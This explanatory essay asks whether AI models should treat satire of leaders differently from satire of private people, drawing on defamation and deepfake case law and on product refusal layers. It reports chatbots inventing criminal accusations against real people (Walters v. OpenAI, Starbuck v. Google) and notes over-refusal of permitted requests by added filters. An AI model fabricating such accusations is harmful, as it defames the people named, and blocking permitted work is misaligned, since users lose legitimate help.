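# Should AI models treat satire of powerful leaders differently from satire of private people?

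## What satire is, who counts as a leader, and where a model decides

People sometimes ask AI models for jokes about real people, in verse or in pictures. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a limerick mocking the president of her country as a vain man who dozes on the job and would sell his own mother for applause. A second user asks for the same limerick, but with the name of the man next door in place of the president's.

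The two limericks are identical except for the name, but their readers and targets are in different positions. Readers of the first already know a lot about the president, so they can tell the exaggeration from the facts, and whether he stays awake is their business because he governs them. Readers of the second may know nothing else about the neighbour, and some will believe he really dozes. The president can reply through a press office and, in some countries, have the author prosecuted. The neighbour can do neither, and he may have to see the author every morning. Courts, legislatures and AI companies disagree about whether these differences should change how the satire is treated.

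### Satire, parody and caricature

Satire criticises a target through exaggeration, ridicule or irony, and its maker does not mean it as literal fact. Judges in Europe have a standard description of satire, which comes from a dispute over a large, rude painting.

In 1998 the Vienna Secession, an artists' association, exhibited Otto Mühl's "Apocalypse", a collage of more than thirty people, many of them well known in Austria, in sexual positions. Mühl took the heads from newspaper photographs, put black bars over eyes, and painted the bodies in a crude, unrealistic style. Meischberger, a member of parliament shown in the collage and a former general secretary of the right-wing Freedom Party, sued. The Vienna Court of Appeal banned the association from showing the painting again and awarded him compensation. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the European Court of Human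 Rights held by four votes to three that the ban violated freedom of expression.

No one, including the Austrian government, argued that the painting purported to show anything real, so the majority considered it a caricature with satirical elements. The judges wrote that satire is "a form of artistic expression and social commentary" that exaggerates and distorts reality and so "naturally aims to provoke and agitate". They said any interference with it therefore needs particularly careful scrutiny, and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the VwGH (2016), later repeated this. The majority added that the painting concerned Meischberger's standing as a politician and hardly his private life, and that politicians have to tolerate more criticism than other people.

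The dissents are at least as useful for thinking about AI models. Judge Loucaides found no satire in the painting because, in his view, an image is satirical only if the observer can detect a meaningful criticism. Judges Spielmann and Jebens accepted that the painting could be satire but would have upheld the ban anyway. They argued that a person's dignity deserves respect whether or not the person is well known, and that Mühl's use of the photograph without Meischberger's consent was a problem in itself. The seven judges could not agree on what follows from calling a work satire, so a developer should not expect the label to resolve much for a model.

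A caricature is a picture or description that exaggerates a real person's features while keeping the person recognisable. It can be insulting or complimentary, and can serve a political purpose or only entertain, according to guidance from the UK's Intellectual Property Office reproduced in the Law Society of Scotland's *A laughing matter*.

In *Deckmyn and Vrijheidsfonds v Vandersteen* (2014), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, defined a parody as something that evokes an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and that expresses humour or mockery. The case arose because a politician from the Flemish party Vlaams Belang handed out calendars at the city of Ghent's New Year reception in 2011. The cover reworked a 1961 comic book in which a character in a white tunic throws coins to a crowd. The calendar showed the mayor of Ghent in the tunic, and people wearing veils and people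 of colour in the crowd. The court held that a parody need not be aimed at the work it borrows from, which matters here because the calendar used the comic only to joke about the mayor. The comic's rightholders sued, and the court held that they had, in principle, a legitimate interest in keeping their work from being associated with a discriminatory message.

The CJEU came close to settling whose reading decides whether something is a parody in *CG and YN v Pelham GmbH and Other* (2026), a case about pastiche, the imitation of an existing work or style. It ruled that a use qualifies as pastiche if a person familiar with the original would recognise it as such. IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) explains that the maker's private intention is irrelevant. The court kept parody, caricature and pastiche distinct but conceded that they overlap. This is copyright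 law and does not bind anyone writing rules for a chatbot. Still, a test based on what the audience would recognise suits a model well, since a model can infer the user's motives only from what the user types.

### Insult, false statements and deepfakes

Insult is the neighbouring category that is hardest to separate from satire. The philosopher Dieter Declercq, in *A Definition of Satire* (2018), argues that satire necessarily has two purposes, to critique and to entertain. On the blog Aesthetics for Birds, he used that test to separate satire from comedy that is only called satire. One of his examples is the German comedian Jan Böhmermann's obscene poem about Turkey's President Erdoğan. A publisher defended it as a crass but necessary attack on totalitarianism, while a member of the European Parliament defended it as a tasteless joke that a free society must tolerate. Declercq objects that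 the politician confused a right to political critique with a right to frivolous ridicule.

By Declercq's standard, the neighbour's limerick may not be satire. If the neighbour has done nothing worth criticising, the poem is plain ridicule, which is often all the person asking wants. A model that wrote only what passed Declercq's test would have to decide whether each joke was morally serious enough, and judges have been wary of grading art. Two of the dissenters at the European Court of Human Rights cited a 1987 German case about a cartoon of a politician as a copulating pig. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to sort good art from bad and accepted the cartoon as art, but ruled against the publisher on grounds of human dignity.

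False statements of fact are easier to recognise in principle. A reader can check whether somebody took money from the church roof fund, even if the accusation is in rhyme, but not whether he would sell his mother for applause. In US law, an official or celebrity who sues over a false statement must also prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. But whether a line counts as a factual allegation can depend on its target. "He dozes on the job" is a routine gibe about a president, but an allegation that could get a neighbour dismissed if he drives a school bus.

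A deepfake is a realistic synthetic or altered image, audio clip or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Its maker may well intend it as satire, but it lacks the visible exaggeration that let everyone in the Vienna case agree that the painting showed nothing real. Mühl's bodies were visibly painted, whereas a current image model can make a comparable scene look like a photograph. In its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, OpenAI warned that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, including political ones.

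### From head of state to classmate

US defamation law divides people into public figures, whose office, fame or part in a controversy makes it harder for them to win damages, and private figures, who are everyone else. The people users want to mock vary much more than these two categories reflect.

Presidents are easy examples because a head of state has office, fame and power together. Other people may have only some of these. A mayor holds office, but most people outside the city wouldn't recognize them. A celebrity is famous but doesn't govern anyone. A billionaire who gives no interviews can have more influence over other people's lives than the mayor and the celebrity combined, yet has no public role to satirize. Someone who went viral once for shouting at a waiter has no power and is famous for a week without having chosen the attention.

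A president's child is known to millions by accident of birth. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a policy that allowed pictures of adult public figures but sought to block photorealistic ones of public figures who are minors, so age mattered more than fame. Broadcasters have been less careful with celebrities' children. When the Scottish comedian Frankie Boyle joked about the disabled son of the model Jordan, Channel 4 defended the material as satirical comment on high-profile people whose lives had played out in the media. Declercq wrote in Aesthetics for Birds that the word "satire" served there as a cover for malice. The classmate is at the far end of the scale, with no office, fame or power, and is usually a minor as well.

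A person's position on the scale can also change. Meischberger was an ordinary member of parliament in 1998, and the European Court of Human Rights observed that by 2007 the public hardly remembered him. The majority counted his obscurity among the reasons why the ban on exhibiting the painting went too far, rather than as grounds for giving him more protection. More prominent people in the painting overshadowed him, and the ban had no limit in time or place, whether or not anyone at a future exhibition would know who he was. A model faces a version of this problem whenever the target retired after its training data were collected.

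A leader's power also depends on who is joking. A mayor has little power over a national newspaper but a great deal over a café owner waiting for a licence.

### Where a product decides

A refusal is a response that declines the task or replaces it with something else, such as a poem praising the president when the user wanted mockery. In a commercial product, a refusal can come from at least five places, though it looks like a single decision to the user.

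The earliest decision point is the training data. OpenAI filters the data for its image models to reduce personal information and limit explicit material. The data also make public figures easier to depict than private people, though no one wrote this down as a rule. In 2025 OpenAI found that GPT-4o could, in many instances, depict a public figure from a text prompt alone. A private person does not appear in the data often enough for that, so a user who wants their likeness has to upload a photograph, which goes through separate checks.

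The behaviour specification comes next. This is a document that states how a developer wants its model to act, and the developer uses it in training and evaluation. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as its formal framework for model behaviour. After the model has learned from its bulk data, further training pushes it towards the conduct the document describes, including when to write the limerick and when to decline.

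The system prompt is the set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Anthropic publishes the main ones for its Claude apps in *System prompts*. In the October 2025 prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, it had Claude write freely about fictional characters but avoid "writing content involving real, named public figures". Taken literally, this rule blocks the limerick about the president but not the one about the neighbour, which is nearly the opposite of what the majority in the Vienna case would have wanted. Claude's other training might still stop a cruel poem about a neighbour. The rule lasted, and in *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, jsynowiec counts public figures among the refusal categories whose wording had settled by early 2026.

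Anthropic does not apply these prompts to its API, which outside developers use to build on the model. The same Claude model could therefore decline a joke in the phone app and write it inside another company's product. Outsiders also cannot inspect all of the instructions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt did not mention, and concluded that crucial portions of the prompt remain unpublished.

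Filters can run both before and after an image is generated. For GPT-4o's image tool, OpenAI described three checks in sequence: the chat model can decline to start the tool, a classifier can block the prompt, and a monitor can block the finished picture before the user sees it. On prompts derived from human testers who were trying to break the rules, the classifier and monitor alone scored 0.955 for avoiding prohibited output and 0.941 for not refusing permissible requests. Adding the chat model's refusals raised the first score to 0.971 and lowered the second to 0.856. On prompts modelled on real-world use, the second score fell only from 0.996 to 0.993. These figures cover every policy area, of which satire is a small part, but they suggest that the permissible requests an extra layer blocks are mostly those near the limit of what is allowed, as satire of real people often is.

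Much then depends on what the filter's designers count as a violation. In its tests of Images 2.5, OpenAI put "religious satire" in a catch-all category of content to protect against, along with fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. Images 2.6 has since succeeded that model and has its own system card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

Finally, the terms of use prohibit users from using the output in certain ways, but they don't change the model's behaviour. A company enforces them mostly after a violation, for instance by suspending an account.

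For these reasons, a text model and an image model from the same company can respond differently to the same joke. Readers can recognise a limerick's genre from its form, but they can mistake a photorealistic picture for a record of a real event, so companies have reason to write stricter rules for pictures. A picture also goes through checks built for images, any one of which can block it after the chat model has agreed to help. A classifier that detects a president's face in a humiliating pose may miss the caption that makes the pose a joke.

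The two kinds of model are becoming harder to separate. Anthropic offers no specialist image generator, but Claude can draw by writing code. Willison found that the September 2026 prompt for Fable 5.1 extended its copyright rules to such drawings. Under that prompt, Claude has to judge a request by what the finished picture would show, whether or not the user names the character. A developer could write the same instruction for caricatures of real people.

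### Six candidate rules

At whichever layer the decision falls, somebody has to choose the rule. There are six main candidates.

- The equal-treatment rule: the target's status makes no difference to what the model will produce.
- The public-role rule: satire of how someone uses a public role gets more latitude than satire of a private person or of private life.
- The power rule: latitude grows with the target's power relative to the person making the joke.
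- The deception rule: what matters is whether people could take the output for a record of real events, whoever it shows.
- The local-law rule: the model follows the speech law of some country, either the user's or the target's.
- The consent rule: the person depicted decides, by giving permission beforehand or by opting out.

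## The American parody rule: Hustler Magazine v. Falwell

American libel law combines two of the six rules. A court asks whether readers could take the words as fact, as under the deception rule. If they could, the court then asks how public the target is, which is similar to the public-role rule. The leading case on satire is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), which began with a fake liquor advertisement.

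### The Campari parody

In November 1983 Hustler, Larry Flynt's pornographic magazine, printed a page that copied the layout of a Campari advertising campaign. In the real advertisements, celebrities talked about their "first time", which turned out to mean their first taste of Campari. Hustler's version was an invented interview with Jerry Falwell, a Baptist pastor and, according to First Amendment Watch's *Emotional Distress*, the founder of the conservative Moral Majority. In it, Falwell's first time was with his mother, in an outhouse, while drunk. Small print at the bottom labeled the page a parody, not to be taken seriously, and the table of contents listed it as fiction.

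Falwell sued for invasion of privacy, libel and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The last is a claim against someone who deliberately or recklessly causes severe distress through outrageous conduct. The trial judge threw out the privacy claim. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the page "as describing actual facts" about Falwell, but it awarded him $200,000 for his distress. A federal appeals court upheld the award. Its judges considered it irrelevant that nobody would believe the page, because the distress claim depended on whether publishing it was outrageous. Under that ruling, satirists could have been liable for causing distress even when their jokes were obviously untrue.

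The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to none. Chief Justice William Rehnquist accepted that most people would find the page repugnant, and he assumed that Hustler meant to hurt Falwell. But people say many things about public affairs out of spite, and the Court had held in 1964 that speakers do not lose First Amendment protection because they act out of hatred. If a bad motive were enough for liability, Rehnquist wrote, political cartoonists would have to pay damages without proof that they had falsely defamed their subjects.

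Rehnquist then reviewed the history of American cartooning. He collected political cartoons himself, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, and Oxford University Press' *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* describes a brief with examples that the national association of editorial cartoonists had sent the Court. His main example was Thomas Nast, who after the Civil War conducted what Rehnquist called a "graphic vendetta" in Harper's Weekly against William "Boss" Tweed and his corrupt associates in New York. Rehnquist also mentioned an early drawing of George Washington as an ass, and how cartoonists used Lincoln's gangling posture and Franklin Roosevelt's jaw. These drawings were often unfair and meant to wound, but he thought American political debate would have been much poorer without them.

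Falwell's lawyers replied that the Hustler parody was not comparable to the cartoons in Harper's Weekly. Rehnquist partly agreed, calling the parody a distant cousin of the famous cartoons "and a rather poor relation at that". He conceded that the public would probably lose little if judges had a principled way to separate the two. But he doubted that such a standard existed and was sure that "outrageousness" did not supply one, because jurors would apply it according to their own tastes and politics. An AI developer who tells a model to refuse "outrageous" satire has the same problem, because the people who rate the model's training examples would also rely on their own tastes and politics.

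The Court therefore held that public officials and public figures cannot recover damages for emotional distress over a caricature like this one unless it contains a false statement of fact published with actual malice. The rule does not cover the right of publicity, which concerns the use of a person's name or face.

### Where the line between public and private comes from

Rehnquist took the actual malice test from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). In March 1960 the newspaper had printed a full-page appeal by civil rights activists. The appeal, which LibreTexts' *Libel and Defamation* reproduces in part, described a "wave of terror" against Black students protesting in the South. L. B. Sullivan, the commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued over it, although it did not name him. The activists had gotten several details wrong, writing, for example, that the police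 had arrested Martin Luther King seven times, when the number was four. An Alabama jury awarded Sullivan $500,000.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. *The Supreme Court quietly upheld a free press precedent* (Bomboy, 2026) recounts that Justice William Brennan judged the case against a national commitment to "uninhibited, robust, and wide-open" debate on public issues. An official had to prove actual malice, because critics who had to guarantee the truth of every detail would hold back true statements as well as false ones. In 1967 the Court extended the test to public figures who hold no office.

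It stopped there in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman, and a magazine of the far-right John Birch Society falsely called him a communist. The Court treated him as a private figure and let the states decide what such a person must prove, provided they required at least negligence. Justice Lewis Powell gave two reasons for the distinction. The first was that private people have "less effective opportunities for rebuttal", in words that Bomboy quotes. The second was that someone who seeks office or enters a public controversy accepts a greater risk of hostile and sometimes false comment. Powell thought a person might become a public figure without choosing to, but only very rarely.

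Neither of Powell's reasons is about power itself, so a billionaire who avoids publicity may have a better claim to private status than a radio host with no influence over anyone's life. Involuntary fame was rare in 1974 but no longer is, as the man who went viral for shouting at a waiter shows. He can post a reply, but few of the people who saw the video will read it. Courts can partly deal with such cases by treating the person as a limited-purpose public figure, who has to meet the higher standard only for statements about a particular controversy.

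The distinction also affects the damages a plaintiff can recover. Under *Gertz*, a private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, but needs to prove actual malice to receive punitive damages or damages presumed without evidence of harm. *Public figures, private figures and why the difference matters* (Kennedy, 2026) discusses a libel case that the New York Times lost in Alabama in August 2026, its first such defeat in more than 60 years. The newspaper had falsely reported that Kai Spears, a former college basketball player, was at the scene of a fatal shooting. The jury awarded him $9.25 million, including $7.5 million in punitive damages.

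### One joke and one accusation

Suppose a user wants her limerick to include one of two false claims about its target. One is that he sold his mother to a circus in return for a standing ovation. The other is that he took $4,000 from the church roof fund.

The circus line is almost certainly not libel against either the president or the neighbour, because no reasonable reader would think it reported an event. The jury in Falwell's case answered the threshold question of whether readers could take the parody as fact before anyone's state of mind became relevant. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court said the protection covers statements that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts about an individual, and it did not limit this to famous individuals.

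Readers could believe the roof-fund line about either man, so the target's status matters a great deal here. The president would have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the author knew the line was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An author who honestly misremembered a news report would not be liable to him. In most states the neighbour would need to show only that the author was careless and that the line harmed the neighbour, for example if he lost his post as church treasurer because of it.

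Many lines fall between these two, like the one about dozing on the job. A model can mostly ignore who the target is if it writes only about circuses, but for a line about money, drink or sex, it needs to consider whether readers could mistake an exaggeration about that target for news.

Unlike Falwell, the neighbour could also in principle recover damages for emotional distress over a joke that nobody believed, because the 1988 holding covers only public officials and public figures. He would have to show extreme conduct. One limerick would rarely qualify, but a limerick pinned to his door every day for a month might.

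Even a private person can lose such a claim when the speech concerns a public matter. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed near the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a Marine killed in Iraq, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". A jury awarded his father, Albert Snyder, $10.9 million, but the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the church. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the signs mostly addressed public questions, such as homosexuality in the military and the moral conduct of the country, and that the picketers stood on public land about 1,000 feet from the funeral. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the family were private people and that the church had attacked them personally while they were grieving.

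Subject matter can therefore protect speech that wounds a private person, but *Snyder* does not protect all mockery of private people. The Court based its ruling on the place and content of the protest, and declined to consider an online text in which the church had attacked the parents directly. *Snyder* would do little to protect a poem about how the man next door chews his food, because that concerns only him.

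### Chatbots in court

The first major American ruling on a chatbot's false statements used nearly the same test as the Falwell jury. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the think tank AEI, ChatGPT warned him that it could not open the link he supplied and had no information from the period of the lawsuit. It then produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the group. Riehl knew within about ninety minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

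Cason gave three independent reasons for her ruling. First, the test in Georgia law is whether readers could reasonably understand a statement "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff", a standard quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025). Cason found that a reader in Riehl's position could not, given the warnings and his experience of the product's mistakes. Second, Walters counted as a public figure, with an audience that he put at 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment, but he could not prove even negligence, let alone actual malice. Cason rejected his argument that releasing a product known to make mistakes was negligent in itself, since that would make OpenAI liable however careful it had been. Third, Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

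The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the ruling offers only limited guidance because the suit was so weak. He also pointed out that a company of OpenAI's size largely sets the industry standard by which a court judges its care. The ruling's weakest part is its reliance on warnings. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters's lawyers had argued that OpenAI resembled a neighbourhood gossip who spreads a story after admitting it may be untrue. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, suggests that disclaimers may count for less as people come to trust AI more. That seems right, since a general warning about errors doesn't show which sentence is wrong, whereas Hustler's small print only confirmed what any reader could see.

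A Delaware judge has since let a stronger case proceed. In July 2026, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit over 22 Google outputs from August to October 2025 that falsely linked him to sexual assault, the January 2021 Capitol riot and other crimes. (He had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot and dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).) At that stage she had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true, so she did not decide whether Google was liable. Google had also assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI output can be defamatory.

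Two of her points could matter to any developer. Both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice. A model has no state of mind in the legal sense, and Adams wrote that he must ultimately trace the malice to the people at Google responsible for the outputs. He may be able to, because he says he wrote to Google's legal department before any of the 22 outputs appeared, and a company that learns of a falsehood and does nothing looks worse than one that never knew. He also offers some odd evidence, including what he says was the chatbot's admission that it had told 2,843,917 users falsehoods about him. Google objected that he wanted the court to believe the same system he called a liar, an objection Adams left for later.

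German law may be less forgiving. In 2026, a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in the AI summaries above its search results (Moody, 2026, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*). The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

In each of these cases, the plaintiff complained about a falsehood that the system presented as information, not about satire. A user who asks for a mocking poem is in a different position from Riehl because she knows the poem is a joke, but the people she sends it to may not. If the model includes an invented theft in the poem, the reader whose understanding counts could be someone who never saw the prompt or any warning. This is a good reason for a model to keep believable accusations out of a joke unless the user supplies a basis for them.

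### The campaign against Sullivan

Two Supreme Court justices want to reconsider the actual malice rule for public figures. On June 29, 2026, the Court declined to hear a challenge from Alan Dershowitz, a retired Harvard law professor who had defended Donald Trump at his 2020 impeachment trial. Dershowitz said CNN had cut part of an answer he gave there and misrepresented his argument. According to the ABA Journal, the appeals court had ruled against him because the evidence pointed to the reporters' "sincere—if mistaken or even overwrought—belief" in their account. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc.* (2026), and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined him, but the Court needs four votes to take a case.

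Thomas argues that the test has no basis in the text, history or structure of the Constitution, and that the founding generation thought public figures had, if anything, stronger claims when someone defamed them. Gorsuch objected on more practical grounds in a 2021 dissent, writing that rules meant to protect debate about high officials increasingly leave "even ordinary Americans without recourse for grievous defamation". Lawyers for the casino billionaire Steve Wynn, whose petition failed in 2025, said *Sullivan* encourages people "to libel first and question never", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to revisit defamation rule criticized by Trump*.

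Defenders answer that the wealthy and powerful would use a weaker test to sue their critics into silence, as Techdirt's *Supreme Court Not Ready to Blow Up Free Speech… Yet* (2025) argues. In July 2026 a judge applied the actual malice test to reject a $3.8 billion claim by Trump's media company against the Washington Post, according to Bomboy. Few publishers could risk a trial over an honest mistake if they might owe that much. Gorsuch's objection is strongest for people who became famous by accident. Dershowitz offered the Court the narrower option of keeping the test for officials, such as a president, and dropping it for public figures who are private citizens, such as celebrities.

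Obvious satire would probably stay protected even if the Supreme Court overruled *Sullivan*. Justice Byron White agreed with the result in Falwell's case but wrote separately that *Sullivan* had little to do with it, because the jury had found no assertion of fact in the page. His reasoning does not depend on the actual malice test. Satire that mixes jokes with factual claims would be at greater legal risk, as would the companies whose models write it.

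### What the First Amendment leaves to companies

All these constitutional rules restrain governments. The First Amendment applied to Falwell's suit, although he was a private citizen suing a private magazine, because a court would have enforced the award under state law. It also restrains legislatures that pass election deepfake laws, but not a company that decides its chatbot will write no jokes about presidents. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that even the private operator of New York's public-access television channels had no First Amendment duties towards the people who wanted to use them.

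American law therefore permits a developer to let its model write the limerick about the president or to have it refuse. The Constitution may also protect the company's freedom to refuse. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Court described a social media platform's selection of posts for its main feed as expressive activity. It is less settled whether a model's output also counts as protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI.

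The law treats a refusal differently if the president's staff demand it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A developer may block jokes about the president because it finds them tasteless or bad for business, but an official who threatens to investigate the developer unless it blocks them would probably violate the First Amendment.

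## Political deepfakes and the parody defence: Kohls v. Bonta

Readers of Hustler's parody of Falwell understood that it was a joke. AI can now imitate a politician's voice so well that some listeners will mistake a parody for a real recording, and in 2024 California passed two laws to address this problem.

### The Harris video

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan. On 26 July 2024 he posted a fake campaign advertisement for Vice President Kamala Harris, narrated by an AI copy of her voice. The voice says she is running because Joe Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate", and calls her a "deep state puppet" and "the ultimate diversity hire".

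Kohls put the word "parody" in the video's title. According to a court brief by Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative legal group representing several opponents of the California laws, Elon Musk reposted the video the same day and it gained over 100 million views. The Associated Press noted at the time that Musk did not mention in his post that the video was a parody. Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that the video "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks.

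As text, the script is about as safe as Hustler's parody ad, because no candidate would introduce herself as a puppet. But the voice sounds real, and someone who heard ten seconds of it in a noisy room might remember only that Harris had said something damaging about Biden.

### What the two laws required

Newsom signed both bills on 17 September 2024. AB 2839 applied to people who made or shared fake election material, and AB 2655 to the platforms that carried it.

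AB 2839 covered "materially deceptive" content, meaning audio or visual media intentionally created or altered by digital means so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The law prohibited such content if it showed a candidate or elected official doing or saying something they had not, and was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials and voting equipment that could undermine confidence in a result. The restrictions began 120 days before an election and could last until 60 days after it, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California.

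Anyone who received the content could sue for damages and legal fees, even if the defendant had only reposted it. Satirists could avoid liability by adding the label "This [media] has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers, says that legislators had replaced an outright exception for satire with the label requirement.

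AB 2655 exempted satire. It required platforms with at least a million Californian users to answer complaints about deceptive election content within 36 hours and to remove or label the content within 72. Candidates and officials could sue a platform that did too little, but nobody could sue it for removing too much, as the law firm Cahill (2026) points out in a brief for X, Musk's platform. A platform that could not tell whether a video was satire therefore had good reason to remove it.

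Both laws reversed the Falwell rule by giving politicians more protection than the neighbour. A candidate could act against a fake that the neighbour would have had to fight with ordinary libel or privacy law. The state said it was protecting voters, and a fake of the neighbour does not change an election. That is a fair reason, but the laws did not apply it consistently. A fake video of a candidate rescuing a child from a fire could mislead voters just as badly, yet neither law restricted it, because it would help the candidate.

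### Why the platform law fell

Judge John Mendez, of the federal court in Sacramento, heard the challenges to both laws. On 5 August 2025 he ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post. He reasoned that deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's job and that adding a label resembles editing, so a state that penalises a platform for failing to do either is treating it as a publisher. He also doubted that platforms could know what every politician had or had not said, since at least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections alone.

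*Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) barred California from enforcing the law against X and the video platform Rumble, without deciding their free speech claims. The state then agreed with Kohls and the other content creators not to enforce it against any service that Section 230 covers.

AI developers may not get the same protection. Section 230 protects companies that host other people's material, and a court could well decide that a company whose model wrote the script and produced the voice helped create the video.

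In September 2025, California appealed the decision on AB 2655 alone to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Cahill, the state argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial choice and only requires them to obey the law. Both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case page lists no decision since. Alliance Defending Freedom has asked the judges to find that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment. If they take up that request, their ruling could affect deepfake laws across the region.

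### Why the speech law fell

Mendez (2025) decided the AB 2839 case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, on free speech grounds on 29 August 2025. He found that the law discriminated by topic, by speaker and by whether the content hurt or helped a candidate. California therefore had to show that the law served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

Mendez agreed that political deepfakes endanger elections and that the state's interest in preventing this was compelling. Legislators had pointed to robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a voice resembling Biden's told people not to vote. But he thought California had chosen the wrong means. People whose reputations suffer can already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. The state could also have banned only lies about when and where to vote, or let only the candidates who were harmed bring a case. Instead, it let almost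 anyone sue and so act, he wrote, "as a censorship czar".

California's expert argued that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for anyone to correct them. The plaintiffs' expert replied that Community Notes, a system in which X users write corrections to posts, and the chatbot Grok already check claims on a large scale. Mendez preferred the plaintiffs' evidence, partly because the state had the burden of proof. This is the least convincing part of his ruling, because a correction doesn't reach people who saw the video before the correction appeared and never went back, and they can be most of a viral video's audience.

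The judge's finding that AB 2839 was too vague is stronger. Whether a fake helps or harms a candidate depends on the viewer, since a clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and anger other voters. The state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video, although Newsom had promised a law against it.

The two sides' positions also seem reversed. California argued that the plaintiffs' work was plainly satire, did not pretend to be authentic, and so fell outside the law. The satirists argued that the law covered them, and Mendez agreed, because ordinary people had mistaken their videos for real ones. One of the plaintiffs was the Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical website. Its lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom recount that the fact-checking site Snopes consulted 15 sources about a Bee article headlined "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death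 of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" before concluding that it had "no basis in fact". Developers should not assume that every reader will recognise satire, even when the joke is this broad.

The injunction covers only the named plaintiffs. It does not affect a separate California law that requires candidates and political committees to disclose their own use of AI in advertisements. *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) listed that law among the rules still in force.

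### Does a label spoil the joke?

Judge Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". Under the law's minimum lettering size, the disclaimer would have filled the whole screen in many of the plaintiffs' videos. California compared its label to the notices identifying who paid for a campaign advertisement. Mendez rejected the comparison because comedians are doing creative work, and a compulsory notice changes that work.

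The state offered to drop the size requirement, but Mendez refused to uphold the labelling rule even without it. He said the law would then single out satire for labelling while leaving more harmful fakes unlabelled. His reasoning is hard to follow, since the rest of AB 2839 banned those fakes outright.

The Harris video suggests that a joke can still work with a label, since Kohls labelled his own version a parody and it went viral anyway. The copy on YouTube now carries both a parody label and the notice "altered or synthetic content", according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. So the objection that labels spoil the joke is strong against a notice that covers the picture but weak against a word in the title.

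A more practical weakness of labels is that they are lost when people share the content. A federal appeals court dealt with this in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), a challenge to Minnesota's deepfake law by Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson. As Monforton and Schulman (2026) summarise the ruling in *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Kohls could not sue because his parody labels meant the law did not cover him, but Franson could because she had reposted such material without a disclaimer. Monforton and Schulman add that a sitting governor and a sitting senator were among those who thought Kohls's video realistic. A developer that wants a label to last should have the model put it inside the picture or the soundtrack, in modest lettering or a few spoken words.

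### Hawaii, Montana and New Mexico

In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down a narrower Hawaii law for similar reasons on 30 January 2026. The law, Act 191, covered only advertisements, and only fakes that a reasonable viewer would believe. It applied from February of each election year until the general election and carried criminal penalties. Distributors could avoid them with a disclaimer that stayed on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as any others in it.

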